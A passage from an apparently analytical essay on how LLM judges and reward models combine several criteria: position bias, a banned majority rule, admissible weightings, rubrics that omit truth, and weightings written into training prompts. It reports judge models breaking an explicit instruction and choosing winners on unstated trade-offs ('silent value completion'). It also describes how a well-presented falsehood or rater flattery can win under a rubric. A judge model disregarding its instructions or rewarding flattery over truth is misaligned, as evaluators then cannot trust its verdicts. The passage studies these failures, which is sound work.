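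Many of these choices depended on the order of the responses. For 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B picked whichever response came first in both orders. Across the models, 577 choices stayed with the same response when the researchers swapped the order, and all of them favoured the response that won on more criteria. The instructions had banned this majority rule, which amounts to giving every criterion the same weight.

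Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem of models picking a winner when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on the five criteria. With reasoning enabled, the models picked a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts, compared with about 21% with reasoning off.

But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that nobody has stated. GPT-6.1-sol was given the actual answers for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the dominance rule, it never picked a winner. Without a rule for conflicts, it picked one 44% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it gave no priority or trade-off to justify the choice. The instructions allowed it to pick winners, but picking one without stating a trade-off is the "silent value completion" described earlier.

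A judge can apply the dominance rule correctly and still declare a winner where people see a conflict. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, and the criteria favored different responses. Under the rule, GPT-6.1-sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 judgments of these pairs. In all 16, its own scores showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from the raters' judgments. Having a program combine the scores would prevent mistakes in applying the rule, but it wouldn't have changed these verdicts.

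### When every weighting is wrong

All the weightings can agree and still be wrong if the criteria omit something that matters. Greco and colleagues assume that the list of criteria is complete, so that two options with the same scores are equally good. If a rubric covers detail, warmth and format but not truth, a well-presented falsehood can score highest on every criterion. Every admissible weighting then favors the wrong response, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

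Like Dawes, Pan and colleagues assume that a higher score on a criterion never makes an option worse. If that assumption fails, a padded response could dominate a short one. They acknowledge that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions between criteria need separate rules.

Comparisons used to narrow the set can carry the same biases as labels in a regression. Suppose an evaluator would defend an accuracy weight w of 0.7, but the rater likes flattery, which the rubric doesn't measure. The rater chooses a response that is 1 point warmer and 1 point less accurate because it is flattering. The resulting inequality requires w to be below 0.5, so the rater's liking for flattery rules out the evaluator's own weighting.

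Greco and colleagues list errors, unstable preferences and hidden criteria among the reasons why no weighting may fit someone's comparisons, so an empty set is a useful warning. But a hidden criterion such as a consistent taste for flattery needn't cause contradictions. It can instead shift the set of weightings that fit, and that set may be narrow enough to look reassuring.

The evaluator can at least trace each limit to one comparison. If the set excludes a weighting they would defend, they can find the comparison that ruled it out, read the two responses, and remove that comparison if flattery swayed the rater. A regression spreads each label's influence over all the weights, so a single bad label is much harder to find. Such checking is practical with four comparisons per rater but not feasible with 20,000.

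### Training without a verdict

Withholding a verdict is a bigger problem in training than in evaluation, because reinforcement learning normally needs a number for each response. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes combining criteria as compressing them into a single reward. Yang and colleagues accept this, use the weights from their AI comparisons as a training reward, and report that doing so improves the trained models.

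A developer can turn a set of admissible weightings into a single reward by using the lowest total that any of them gives. With accuracy weights between 1/3 and 2/3, a response that scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for warmth has a total between 4 and 6, so its reward is 4. A response that scores 5 on both gets 5. This method favours balanced responses, a preference that the evaluator never declared. The developer could instead train only on pairs of responses that every weighting in the set ranks the same way. The model would then get no direct guidance on the conflicts left out, but it would still have to resolve such conflicts in its answers.

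A third option is to train for every weighting at once. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weights into the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward the model according to those weights. During training, a second process shifts the choice of weights towards those on which the model currently does worst. This produces a single model that can follow different weightings. On most of their tasks, which had up to three objectives, it offered better trade-offs than the other methods they tested.

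This postpones the decision until someone uses the model. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a user who asks how to make a bomb, and few developers would let that user request 100% helpfulness. A developer could limit which weights the prompt may contain, but someone would have to choose and defend those limits, which would again be an admissible set.
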